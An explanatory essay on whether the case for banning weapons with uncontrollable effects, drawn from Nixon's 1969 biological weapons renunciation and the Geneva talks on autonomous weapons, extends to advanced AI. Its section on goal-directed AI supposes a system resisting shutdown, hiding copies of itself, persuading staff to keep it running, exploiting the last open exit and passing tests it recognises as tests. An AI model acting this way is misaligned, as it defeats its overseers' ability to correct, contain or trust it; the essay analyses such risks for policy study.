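# Does the case for banning weapons with uncontrollable effects apply to advanced AI?

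## The argument from uncontrollable effects

President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare for the United States on 25 November 1969, saying in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that it "has massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva, would similarly forbid the use of weapons that choose their own targets if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited".

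Both rest on the uncontrollable-effects argument, the claim that a weapon is a good candidate for prohibition if nobody can contain or predict its effects. Containment means keeping a weapon's effects within an intended area, period and set of targets. Predictability is how well users can say in advance what the weapon will do in given conditions. A weapon can have one of these properties without the other. A bomb with a faulty fuse is unpredictable, yet its blast reaches no further than any other bomb's. Doctors may know well how a contagious disease behaves and still be unable to stop it at a border.

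Whether the argument also holds for artificial intelligence depends on its premises, and there are more of them than Nixon's one sentence suggests.

### Arms control between rivals

Arms control is diplomacy that restricts particular weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, count restrictions on developing, testing, producing, deploying and using them. These restrictions can vary widely in severity. A limit on numbers lets each side keep some of its weapons. For example, the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, capped American and Russian nuclear warheads. A rule on use governs what armies may do with their weapons without limiting the arsenal itself. Nixon's remarks included this kind of commitment on chemical weapons, since he promised only that the United States would never use them first. A full prohibition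 goes further. The standard example is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons.

The uncontrollable-effects argument favours banning a weapon over capping its stockpile. If two rivals each scrap half their warheads, a war between them would probably do less damage. But scrapping half a stock of a contagious agent may achieve nothing, because a single release of what remains can start the same epidemic.

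No court can enforce an arms treaty against a state in the way that courts enforce commercial contracts. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers can back up their promises with evidence, explain that states generally rely on reciprocity instead. Each state holds back because it expects the others to build the weapon too if it cheats. This threat works only if cheating is detected. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the rival is cheating and start its own secret programme for fear of falling behind. Much of arms control is therefore about verification, which is how parties to a treaty check that the others are complying.

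The record is mixed. Early in the twentieth century states genuinely wanted mutual restraint on submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas, and could not sustain it in wartime. Brundage and colleagues count the later treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers among the successes, though Bashar al-Assad still used chemical weapons against Syrian civilians and paid little for it. From this history they draw four conditions that make success more likely:

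1. There is a clear line between the weapons the agreement forbids and the ones it permits.
2. The perceived horribleness of the weapon outweighs its military value.
3. States can tell whether the others are complying.
4. The agreement needs only a few states to work.

Uncontrollable effects bear directly on only one of these, the balance of horror against military value, because they make a weapon more frightening and usually less useful. They don't make hidden stockpiles easier to find or the weapon easier to define. So even where the argument is sound, it can show that a weapon is worth banning without showing whether the ban would hold.

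### The legal route

One version of the argument runs through international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how states and armed groups fight, whoever started the war. IHL requires attackers to direct their attacks at military targets and not at civilians (distinction). It forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive beside the military gain (proportionality), and it obliges them to take feasible steps to spare civilians (precautions). A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can aim it at a specific military target, or if nobody can limit its effects as IHL requires. The legal route then goes like this:

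1. Nobody can aim the weapon at a specific military target, or nobody can limit its effects.
2. IHL forbids attacks with such a weapon.
3. So the weapon has no lawful use.
4. States should not make or keep a weapon that has no lawful use.
5. So states should prohibit it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation most closely associated with IHL, reads the Geneva rule this way. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the clause on effects, and a requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable, as implementing IHL's existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

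Premise 1 has to hold nearly everywhere. Under the Geneva draft, governments reviewing a new weapon consider whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The argument leads to a ban only if the answer is "all". If the answer is "some", IHL yields only a rule about when and where to use the weapon. One argument for restricting autonomous weapons, listed by Brundage and colleagues, is that the technology of 2020 could not lawfully operate except in isolated cases, such as under the sea, where there are no civilians. This is a strong reason to keep such weapons out of cities, but it implies that they have some lawful uses, and one is enough to defeat step 3.

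Premise 4 is a separate commitment, and governments can accept the earlier premises without it. The December 2025 draft included a paragraph under which states were to refrain from manufacturing or stockpiling autonomous weapons that they could not use in compliance with IHL. The chair removed that paragraph in September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The dispute was partly over wording, so the deletion does not amount to support for stockpiling unlawful weapons, but it does show that a rule against use does not automatically include a rule against possession.

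### The self-interest route

The other version leaves the law aside and appeals to the owner's own safety:

1. The weapon's effects may come back on the state that uses it, or escape before anyone uses it at all.
2. Because the effects are so hard to steer, commanders cannot count on the weapon for a particular military result.
3. So a state that gives it up loses little.
4. The state gains safety if its rivals give it up too.
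5. So a ban serves every state that could build the weapon.

Nixon's stated reasons are closer to this version. He warned of "global epidemics" and of harm to the health of future generations, and a global epidemic would also affect the country that started it. He did not argue from the laws of war in his remarks on biological weapons.

For this route to work, the weapon has to endanger its owner. If it harms only other people when it goes wrong, its owner has a moral reason to stop but little selfish reason. Governments also have to believe in the danger before they have suffered from it. And premise 2 has to cover every use a state might have for the weapon, including threats, because a weapon too dangerous to fire can still be worth owning if it frightens an enemy. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, the doctrine of mutual assured destruction held that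 neither superpower could win a nuclear war, yet both went on building larger weapons and putting more warheads on each missile. Later arms control between them mostly removed or limited what each side found destabilising.

The route is also odd because, if premises 1 to 3 are true, a state has reason to give up the weapon alone, without a treaty. Nixon more or less did so, hoping that other nations would follow but not requiring them to act first. A treaty adds the protection described in premise 4, against someone else's accident or bad judgement. This matters a lot when effects cross borders, since giving up the weapon does not protect a country from a neighbour's leak. But the treaty is most valuable when a rival thinks it has found a way to exploit the weapon, which is also when the rival has the least reason to sign.

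### Two kinds of AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy drone is an established example. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives onto the source with a warhead. People decide in advance that the target will be a radar, but the drone selects which radar to attack and when. Under the Geneva draft, a system can still count as an autonomous weapon even if a person sets the parameters of the target.

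Strategic AI is AI that could change the balance of power between states, and much of it does not directly control weapons. For example, Fujimoto and Benz describe how the American military's Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme uses AI to take in and analyse battlefield information, with increasing speed and autonomy, so that commanders can decide faster. One of the programme's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. The AI in that design does not launch weapons, but it shapes what commanders know in the minutes when they might have to make a decision about nuclear weapons. Strategic AI also includes very capable general-purpose systems. The most extreme case is superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

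The argument may apply differently to these two. A Harpy carries one warhead a limited distance, so if it picks the wrong target, the damage is confined to that strike. (Large numbers of such weapons reacting to one another might be different.) But it is doubtful whether each strike can be predicted. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time but had returned to civilian use before the weapon struck it. IHL exists to deal with mistakes like this, so the legal route has some basis here. The self-interest route has less, since the people at risk are mostly those near the target.

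The legal route is hard to apply to strategic AI. IHL governs the conduct of war, and a general-purpose model that a company trains in peacetime is not obviously a weapon and carries out no attack. Premise 1 of the self-interest route does seem to hold, because danger to the owner is central to the worry about losing control of AI. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it, and those operators would be among the first people exposed. Premise 2 is harder to support, because such a system might be extremely useful until control failed.

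The line between the two categories is also unclear. The definition that the Geneva group adopted in September 2026 depends on what a combination of weapons and other components can do, as Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Read literally, the definition could cover a sensor or an analysis program simply because its output may be used in a strike. Some of the software in a command network might then need the legal review that many states must give new weapons.

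### What the comparison turns on

The argument's premise, that a weapon's effects can't be controlled, may be less true of AI than of smallpox. Nobody has redesigned smallpox to stop at a border, and perhaps nobody can. But engineers choose how far a drone flies and how long it searches, and they may learn to make general-purpose systems more controllable. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020 that research might make it easier to trace and interpret what AI systems do. If the uncontrollability is temporary, it may support a pause or a set of conditions better than a permanent ban.

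With AI, it is unclear who the owner is, so it is also unclear whether danger to the owner would produce restraint. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, observe that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies are driving AI, and that companies may give too little weight to the national interest. A firm racing its competitors could accept a risk that its own government would refuse. The government might also accept the risk because of a rival abroad.

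Brundage and colleagues expect broad bans on AI to fail because the technology has so many uses, but are more hopeful about bans on specific military applications. The states that would give up the most are unconvinced even by those. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a report on the Geneva talks of that November, says that most states favour a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and that the reluctant ones are countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia. The Russian delegate had already told a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the weapons have "big advantages" and can reduce harm in war. Russia was rejecting the legal route's first premise as well as stating what it would lose.

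A ban on advanced AI would need a definition of what is banned and a way to check for it. The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles faced a small version of this problem. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz write that the two were identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors of AI could count some physical things, above all the chips that run it, but people can copy code and trained models at almost no cost. According to Fujimoto and Benz, there is not yet any measurement of an AI system that would reveal a harmful outcome in advance and that experts on both sides would accept as they accepted a neutron count.

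## Ways a weapon's effects escape control

People call a weapon uncontrollable for at least five reasons. Its users may be unable to aim it. Its effects may spread far from where it was used, or last long after the war. The size or kind of its effects may be impossible to predict. And its users may be unable to call it back. Few weapons have all five properties, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another, so it matters which of them AI has.

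### What "uncontrollable" covers

Soldiers can't aim gas released from cylinders. The British planned to use 5,100 cylinders holding 140 tons of chlorine at the Battle of Loos in 1915. Engineers could choose when and where to open the valves, but after that the wind carried the cloud, and in some places, according to the National Army Museum, it blew back into British trenches. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* reports 2,632 British gas casualties, of whom seven died. Gas therefore endangered the side using it, as the self-interest route requires, but seven deaths in a battle of that size were a weak reason to give it up.

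A moored sea mine stays where a navy lays it until its cable breaks. Then currents, waves and wind carry it. In March 2022, a few weeks into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia said that Ukraine had laid about 370 old mines off Odesa and that any that broke loose would drift south. Ukraine accused Russia of setting mines adrift on purpose. Whoever was responsible, mines can keep circulating in a sea as enclosed as the Black Sea, as RAND's *The Drifting Menace* (2022) points out. About a week after Russia's statement, a mine turned up near the entrance to the Bosphorus, at the opposite end of the sea from Odesa.

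These mines are hard to find. Only about a third of a drifting mine shows above the water, and navigation radar can't detect it, according to *Multinational Mine Countermeasures Operation in the Black Sea* (Tănase, 2025). A ship travelling at 12 knots that spots one 180 metres ahead has about 30 seconds to avoid it. By October 2026 six countries had neutralised 161 mines, according to Romanian figures in a Ukrainian news report, *У Чорному морі з початку війни знешкоджено понад 160 хв* (РБК-Україна, 2026). Ukraine neutralised 133 of them, but Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria, which are not parties to the war, had to neutralise 26.

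A landmine stays where an army buried it, but even if the army recorded the exact spot, the mine will still explode years later under whoever steps there. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In Syria, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, in the year after the Assad government fell, because civilians were going home to land that still held explosives. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports at least 65 countries and other areas with known or suspected anti-personnel mines. The legal route fits this kind of harm better than the self-interest route, since the army that laid the mines has often left.

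Castle Bravo is the standard example of a weapon whose effect was larger than its makers predicted. The United States conducted this thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. According to Brookings, the designers had not realised how much the device's lithium fuel would add to the explosion. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, and about 665 islanders received excessive radiation.

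Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue in *Castle Bravo*, a history drawn from the task force's records, that the surprise yield did not cause the disaster. They think the inhabited atolls would have received fallout even at the predicted yield, because the height and shape of the cloud don't depend strongly on the size of the explosion. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud not greatly different from Bravo's. Kunkle worked at the laboratory that designed the device, so he was not neutral, but the cloud measurements support him. Eleven days before the test, Los Alamos had told its scientific leaders that 15 megatons was possible, though not expected. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already used an even higher figure to set safe distances for aircraft, which may have saved lives. If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, the planners protected the aircrews against a larger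 explosion than they expected but did not protect the islanders even from the fallout of the expected one.

NotPetya, malware from June 2017, is an example of a weapon that could not be recalled. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, it entered through an update to MeDoc, tax software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and encrypted the hard drives of Windows computers. Britain and the United States attributed it to Russia in February 2018, as Fortune (2018) reported. About 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, the intended target, but the worm also reached multinational companies. At the shipping firm Maersk, it disrupted loading and unloading at 76 ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*.

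NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims had no way to pay and recover their files, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An early tally of companies' reported losses came to $1.2 billion. The White House later estimated the total damage at $10 billion, and six multinationals, led by the drug company Merck, reported about $2.3 billion in losses between them. A government that regretted the attack on the second day could have done very little about it.

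### Three models of how harm adds up

Some simple arithmetic shows which of these weapons a user can make safer by using less of them.

If a weapon's errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one error in *n* engagements is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the error rate. A drone that picks the wrong target in 1% of its engagements therefore has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of making at least one error over a campaign of 100 engagements. But the total is likely to stay small. The expected number of errors is one, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. The commander can reduce the risk by limiting the number of engagements. With ten, the chance of any error falls to just under 10%. Limits on area and time also reduce the risk, because they restrict how many targets the weapon can encounter.

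Now suppose that a hundred drones, each making one strike, run the same software, and that there is a 1% chance of a flaw that makes every one of them hit the wrong target. The expected number of errors is still one, since 1% of 100 is 1. But the chance that all hundred strikes go wrong is 1%, whereas if each drone had an independent 1% chance of error, it would be 0.01^100, which is effectively zero. The fleet would also look safer than it is, because it would usually have no errors on its record until every strike went wrong at once. A cap on the number of drones still helps, because ten drones can make at most ten wrong strikes. Sending them out a few at a time also helps, because the commander can ground the rest after the first mistake.

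Effects that spread by themselves follow a different rule. Suppose each infected computer infects *R* others on average. One case leads to *R* more, those lead to *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is 1 + *R* + *R*² + ... = 1/(1 − *R*). That is 10 cases at *R* = 0.9 and 20 at *R* = 0.95, so if *R* is slightly underestimated, the damage can be twice what was predicted. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. At *R* = 2, the twentieth round alone contains more than a million new cases. Real outbreaks stop because the first few cases happen to infect nobody, because they run out of hosts, or because people intervene, but whoever started the outbreak does not control when it stops.

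The attacker controls only the number of initial cases. Halving that number halves the expected total if *R* is below 1, but only delays the outbreak by one round if *R* is 2. Others can lower *R* afterwards by patching computers or vaccinating patients, but the attacker can no longer limit the total. Among the five weapons above, only NotPetya spreads this way. A drifting mine travels a long way but doesn't multiply, so 370 mines can cause at most 370 explosions.

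### Autonomous weapons

Most autonomous weapons belong with the first two models because, like the Harpy, they have a limited reach and don't multiply. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, many systems now in service are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The main exception is landmines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and which armies have used with far fewer restrictions.

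The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the duration, scale and area of an autonomous weapon's operation, and to require that people can supervise it and switch it off. These are good remedies for independent errors, but less complete ones when nobody knows the error rate. A weapon that keeps learning may change how it works after launch. A swarm of drones may show emergent behaviour, which arises from their interaction and which nobody programmed into any one of them. The ICRC argues that a commander using a complex swarm would have only probabilities to go on, and concludes that such swarms would likely be indiscriminate by nature if they rely on machine learning.

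This reasoning is incomplete, because artillery commanders also work with probabilities. They know roughly how far shells scatter and plan around it. The swarm may differ because nobody has reliable probabilities for it, especially in war, when the enemy is trying to change them. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and deceptive countermeasures among the dangers. If an enemy finds a decoy that fools one drone, it can use the same decoy on every drone with the same software. Drones that seemed to make errors independently in testing could then all make the same error in battle.

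Even so, commanders can contain a swarm that they can't predict. If its batteries last half an hour and it flies over an empty stretch of sea, the consequences of any surprise will probably stay there. The Black Sea mines were predictable but not contained. Russia correctly forecast that they would drift south, and they still reached Turkey. The mines support the uncontrollable-effects argument better than the swarm does, because more research into ocean currents would not have stopped them. Commanders can already use the swarm more safely by limiting where and how long it flies, which is far less restrictive than a ban.

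### Advanced AI and the pursuit of goals

How advanced general-purpose AI could escape control depends partly on where it runs. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can in principle switch the model off, although it can't undo what the model has already done. If someone steals the trained model, or the company publishes it, other people can copy it and nobody can recall every copy. The model is then persistent, but it isn't a worm, because people do the copying. A system that could break into other computers and install itself would be closer to NotPetya. Its *R* might be lower, because NotPetya ran on ordinary Windows machines while the largest AI models need expensive chips.

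The effects of a general-purpose AI system are harder to forecast than those of the Castle Bravo nuclear test. The bomb's designers misjudged the size of the explosion, but they knew to expect an explosion. The same AI system might both write software and advise a military commander, so even the kind of harm it could cause is uncertain in advance.

None of the three models describes a system that pursues goals. Here, a system is goal-directed if it selects actions by how likely they are to bring about some result, and looks for another route when one fails. This doesn't require feelings or malice. A chess program does it whenever its opponent blocks an attack. The opponent can't predict the program's next move, only that it will probably be a good one. This is harmless because the program can only move chess pieces. The worry is about a system that is just as persistent but has access to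 computers, money and people. Almost any goal could give such a system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal once it stops running. Whether advanced AI will behave this way is partly an empirical question, and developers already test their systems for it.

A pathogen's spread is a poor model of how a goal-directed AI system might escape control, because the system might anticipate a countermeasure and act before anyone used it. For instance, it might hide a copy of itself or persuade an employee to leave it running. When a city closes its schools, each infected person infects fewer others on average, and the virus cannot plan around the closure. A mutation may defeat a vaccine, but it arises by chance and spreads only if it happens to help the virus.

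If a computer network has 100 ways out and its administrators have closed 98, a worm that tries exits at random escapes on 2% of its attempts. Closing one more exit halves that to 1%. But it gains the administrators almost nothing against a system that can work out which exits are open, because that system will use the last one. Safety against a capable planner depends mostly on the weakest point, so it doesn't reliably improve with each extra precaution, as safety against a blind process does.

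Tests would also give the administrators weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a vaccine or a fuse. An AI system that could distinguish a test from real use might pass the test and then act differently, which a virus can't do. The number of copies may also be a bad measure of the danger. Epidemiologists count cases because the harm grows with them, but a single AI system could do great damage if a government relied on its advice.

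The pathogen comparison overstates the danger of AI in one way, because developers can try to make accepting correction one of a system's aims. If they succeed, the system could help with its own containment by reporting its mistakes or declining to copy itself. If they fail, the limits on area, time and number of strikes that work for a drone like the Harpy may not work for the system, because it might look for ways around them, which the drone doesn't do.

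## Why the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969

Nixon warned of the "potentially uncontrollable consequences" of biological weapons at the end of a six-month review in which American officials had disagreed about whether anyone could control the weapons. In the review's papers, which are now public, officials give several reasons for dropping the weapons, and only some concern epidemics.

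### The review

On 30 April 1969, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to ask for a study of chemical and biological warfare. Laird expected criticism of the government's policies to grow, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), a guide to the declassified documents. Much of the criticism was about chemicals. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's main report for the resulting review, mentioned a series of accidents since early 1968, a dispute over transporting and storing chemical agents, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

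Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). He asked agencies to examine the foreign threat, the possible uses of the weapons, testing, stockpiles, and whether to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the first use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

The biological programme was small. It cost $36.4 million a year, about four-fifths of it for research, while the chemical programme was due to receive $172 million. The armed forces had eight aircraft sprayers for germs and no missiles ready to carry them. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the stocks came to pounds, not tons. (He was presumably leaving out crop diseases, since replacing decayed wheat rust took 16 tons a year.)

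The President's Science Advisory Committee finished its own study that summer. Its members found the weapons slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and saw a risk of lasting infection in animals. They recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed the recommendations and sent them to Kissinger on 22 October. Kissinger also had papers from Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague, who argued that the weapons carried high risks and had little use.

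The National Security Council met on 18 November. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes and Kissinger's options paper. Nixon could keep a full arsenal, keep only incapacitants (agents meant to disable people for some days without killing them), keep research for both attack and defence, or keep research for defence alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs preferred the last option, and Nixon announced that choice a week later.

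### The dispute over control

National Security Council staff wrote in October that biological weapons were "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could confidently confine their effects even to a large target area, and "relatively unreliable", because the effects were hard to predict. *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, written for a meeting that month, calls both their effectiveness and their controllability "admittedly questionable".

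A military options paper took a different view, calling the weapons reliable and controllable. The interdepartmental report of 10 November was written to accommodate everyone. Its case against lethal germs began with the point that control over the affected area was "uncertain". A footnote then said that the weapons needed large safety zones, but that tests so far suggested control was possible in anything short of a strategic attack.

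Both sides could have been partly right, because control depends on which germ an army uses and how much of it. The stocks that the Defense Department later destroyed included 220 pounds of anthrax, which hardly ever passes from one person to another, so an anthrax attack would largely be limited to the people and animals that took in the spores. Who took them in would depend on the wind, as it did with the chlorine at Loos. Researchers can measure how far a cloud drifts over a test range, but they have no comparable way to test how far smallpox would spread across a continent. The interdepartmental group wrote that disease could spread beyond the first victims "with some agents". Nixon's warning of global epidemics was true of biological warfare in general, but it did not describe the anthrax in the US stockpile well.

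On 30 October, Kissinger asked whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic in Western Europe would not spread to Eastern Europe, according to the minutes in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, replied that "the population could be prepared". An attacker does know which disease it has chosen and may be able to vaccinate against it. But the interdepartmental group reported eleven days later that no country was known to have effective protection against large attacks or attacks with several agents.

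Nobody at the October meeting thought the weapons were weak. Vannoy said they would be highly effective against civilians, and Henry Loomis of the United States Information Agency said American experiments suggested they would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. Researchers had tested simulated agents in real cities, dropping light bulbs filled with them in the New York subway and spraying them from briefcases at Washington's National Airport. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, says the programme had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years when Nixon stopped it.

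Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, still expected the armed forces to choose germs only in rare circumstances, because of the incubation period and the uncertain human response. This is compatible with what Vannoy and Loomis said, because a weapon may kill a great many people in a city and still be useless to a commander who needs to know which day a garrison will be too ill to fight.

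McRae's comments on incapacitants are probably the best evidence that controllability affected officials' judgement. He thought an effective chemical incapacitant would be more useful than a biological one because it would work quickly, have predictable effects and not be contagious. But BZ, the chemical incapacitant the United States already had, also had highly variable effects. This made it unattractive, and the interdepartmental group thought the armed forces were unlikely to use it. Nixon extended his no-first-use promise to incapacitating chemicals but kept the right to own them, so BZ was not banned despite its unpredictability.

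### Why renunciation cost so little

The uncertainty mattered more because the United States didn't need biological weapons. It had nuclear weapons, which officials thought would deter a major biological attack. The National Security Council staff also thought that germs would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and that a biological counterattack would come too late. DuBridge told Nixon that incubation might take two weeks and retaliation another two. This delay was unrelated to control, since even a germ that stayed where an army put it would have been slow.

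At the October meeting Kissinger asked why the country would need biological weapons if it was already using nuclear ones. Vannoy answered that it would depend on how much destruction the government wanted. He then made a better argument, that a strict agreement on nuclear arms might leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological force without one of its own. In November Wheeler asked Nixon to keep the stocks, but in the same statement said that a biological attack would require a massive conventional or nuclear response. If so, biological weapons added little to the threat that the Soviet Union already faced. A country without nuclear weapons could not have reasoned this way, and might have found the same uncontrollable weapon worth keeping.

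The Joint Chiefs had a case for keeping biological weapons. The weapons were cheap, and losing the ability to respond could be catastrophic. The plant at Pine Bluff, in Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but would need two to three years to reopen if the government closed it. Yet Wheeler conceded later in the meeting that "We don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW" (biological and chemical warfare), and said he would like a minimal defensive research programme. Kissinger had remarked in October that the low priority of biological warfare was already a form of tacit arms control.

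Laird wanted to protect the chemical programme. He told Nixon that biological weapons did not deter anyone, and that people who opposed biological warfare also turned against chemical warfare, which he considered necessary for deterrence. The day before, he had told Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare, though they could support biological research. The National Security Council's written decision, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), begins by abolishing the joint term "chemical and biological warfare". It then keeps a chemical arsenal for deterrence and retaliation, and allows the existing stocks in Germany to stay there. According to Mauroni, Congress and others kept treating the two kinds of weapon together, which hurt the effort to modernise the chemical arsenal.

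Public opinion was another reason to renounce biological weapons. DuBridge wanted wide publicity for any renunciation, to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". Nixon told the November meeting that public relations were very important, and afterwards had Kissinger present the decision to White House staff as something Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved. But the public also disliked chemical weapons, so revulsion does not explain why Nixon kept those and gave up biological ones. Officials themselves pointed to differences in speed, control and deterrent value.

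A powerful state also has a selfish reason to discourage weapons that poorer states can afford. When Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, everyone at the October meeting agreed that they could. The interdepartmental group thought that even a limited modern industrial base would be enough to make crude weapons. It also thought that if the United States gave up lethal germs, it would benefit from getting others to do the same. Nobody at the two meetings gave this as the main reason, and Nixon, who had little to gain from telling weaker states how useful the weapon might be to them, left it out of his remarks.

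All these considerations favoured renunciation, so the record doesn't show how much each one mattered. The minutes contain what people argued in front of the president, which may not be what persuaded him. Wampler points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

### The toxin decision

Nixon's announcement did not address toxins, which are poisons that living organisms make, such as botulinum toxin and snake venom. This omission allows a partial test of his stated reason. Toxins can be extremely deadly, but they don't reproduce, so they can't spread from one victim to the next. If the United States gave up germs because their spread couldn't be controlled, that reason did not apply to toxins.

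In December 1969, DuBridge wrote that the ability to replicate distinguished biological agents from chemical ones, and he agreed that toxins should count as chemicals. Michael Guhin, on Kissinger's staff, also recommended treating toxins as chemicals and judging them by their military value. The United States had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a disabling toxin from staphylococcus bacteria. The Joint Chiefs thought only the disabling toxin deserved further research.

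Nobody in the United States could yet produce these toxins by purely chemical means. To make them, the government would have had to keep growing bacteria in the kind of plant it had just promised to do without. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a set of document summaries, mentions a New York Times article alleging that agencies disagreed about whether the president's announcement covered toxins.

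In *Memorandum From the President’s Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, DuBridge supported a compromise that would give up toxins from living organisms but let the Defense Department develop synthetic ones. He thought this would answer most critics, because the government would clearly have no military need for biological production at Pine Bluff. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep both production methods open. On 20 February 1970 Nixon rejected both positions and renounced all toxin weapons, however they were made, keeping only research for defence.

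The fear of epidemics cannot explain the toxin decision, and neither can the plant at Pine Bluff, since DuBridge's compromise would have dealt with it. Credibility probably explains more. To keep toxins, a government that had just renounced germ warfare would have had to tell the public that its botulinum cartridges were really chemicals. Toxins also had little military value, so the United States would lose almost nothing from a simple and complete renunciation. Meanwhile it kept its nerve gas, which was no more contagious than toxins but which the Joint Chiefs valued much more. Nixon may still have been sincere about epidemics in November, but a few months later low military value and public credibility were enough to produce a similar renunciation without the fear of epidemics.

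### A treaty without inspections

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons in July 1969 and revised its draft in August. The draft banned producing, possessing or using the weapons. It allowed complaints to be investigated through the United Nations but did not provide for routine inspections. At first it had little support. The Soviet Union and most other members of the disarmament conference in Geneva wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together. When Nixon endorsed the draft's principles in November, he said that only Canada had backed it.

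American officials knew they could not check compliance. Vannoy said in October that without on-site inspection the United States had "zero capability" to find out whether a country could produce the weapons, and the CIA's representative agreed. Kissinger added that it would be even harder to tell whether a biological weapons plant was meant for offence or defence than to identify the plant. Defence requires some of the same work as offence. The Joint Chiefs argued that researchers must study attacks to know what to defend against, and Nixon's decision memorandum allowed research into the offensive aspects of germs where defence required it.

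American officials were willing to accept a treaty they could not verify because the United States was disarming anyway. The interdepartmental group wrote that if the country limited itself to research, its security would be no worse under the British treaty than without one, and the treaty might inhibit others. Richard Pedersen of the State Department similarly argued that after a unilateral limitation, the government could support the treaty for whatever the treaty obtained from other countries. This reasoning follows when a country gives up a weapon out of self-interest, because a weapon that is useless to its owner stays useless even if a rival cheats. However, the interdepartmental group thought that accepting one unverifiable treaty would make it harder to refuse others.

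In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint treaty, and in 1972 countries began signing the BWC. The treaty has no inspection system. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Nixon had promised that American intelligence would watch other countries' programmes, but Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, had planned to begin his briefing at the November 1969 meeting by admitting that knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was "very limited".

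### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise and worked alongside military laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It developed anthrax, but also plague and smallpox, which spread between people and are much closer to the weapons Nixon had described. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* recounts that Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, later admitted that the offensive programme had continued throughout the Cold War.

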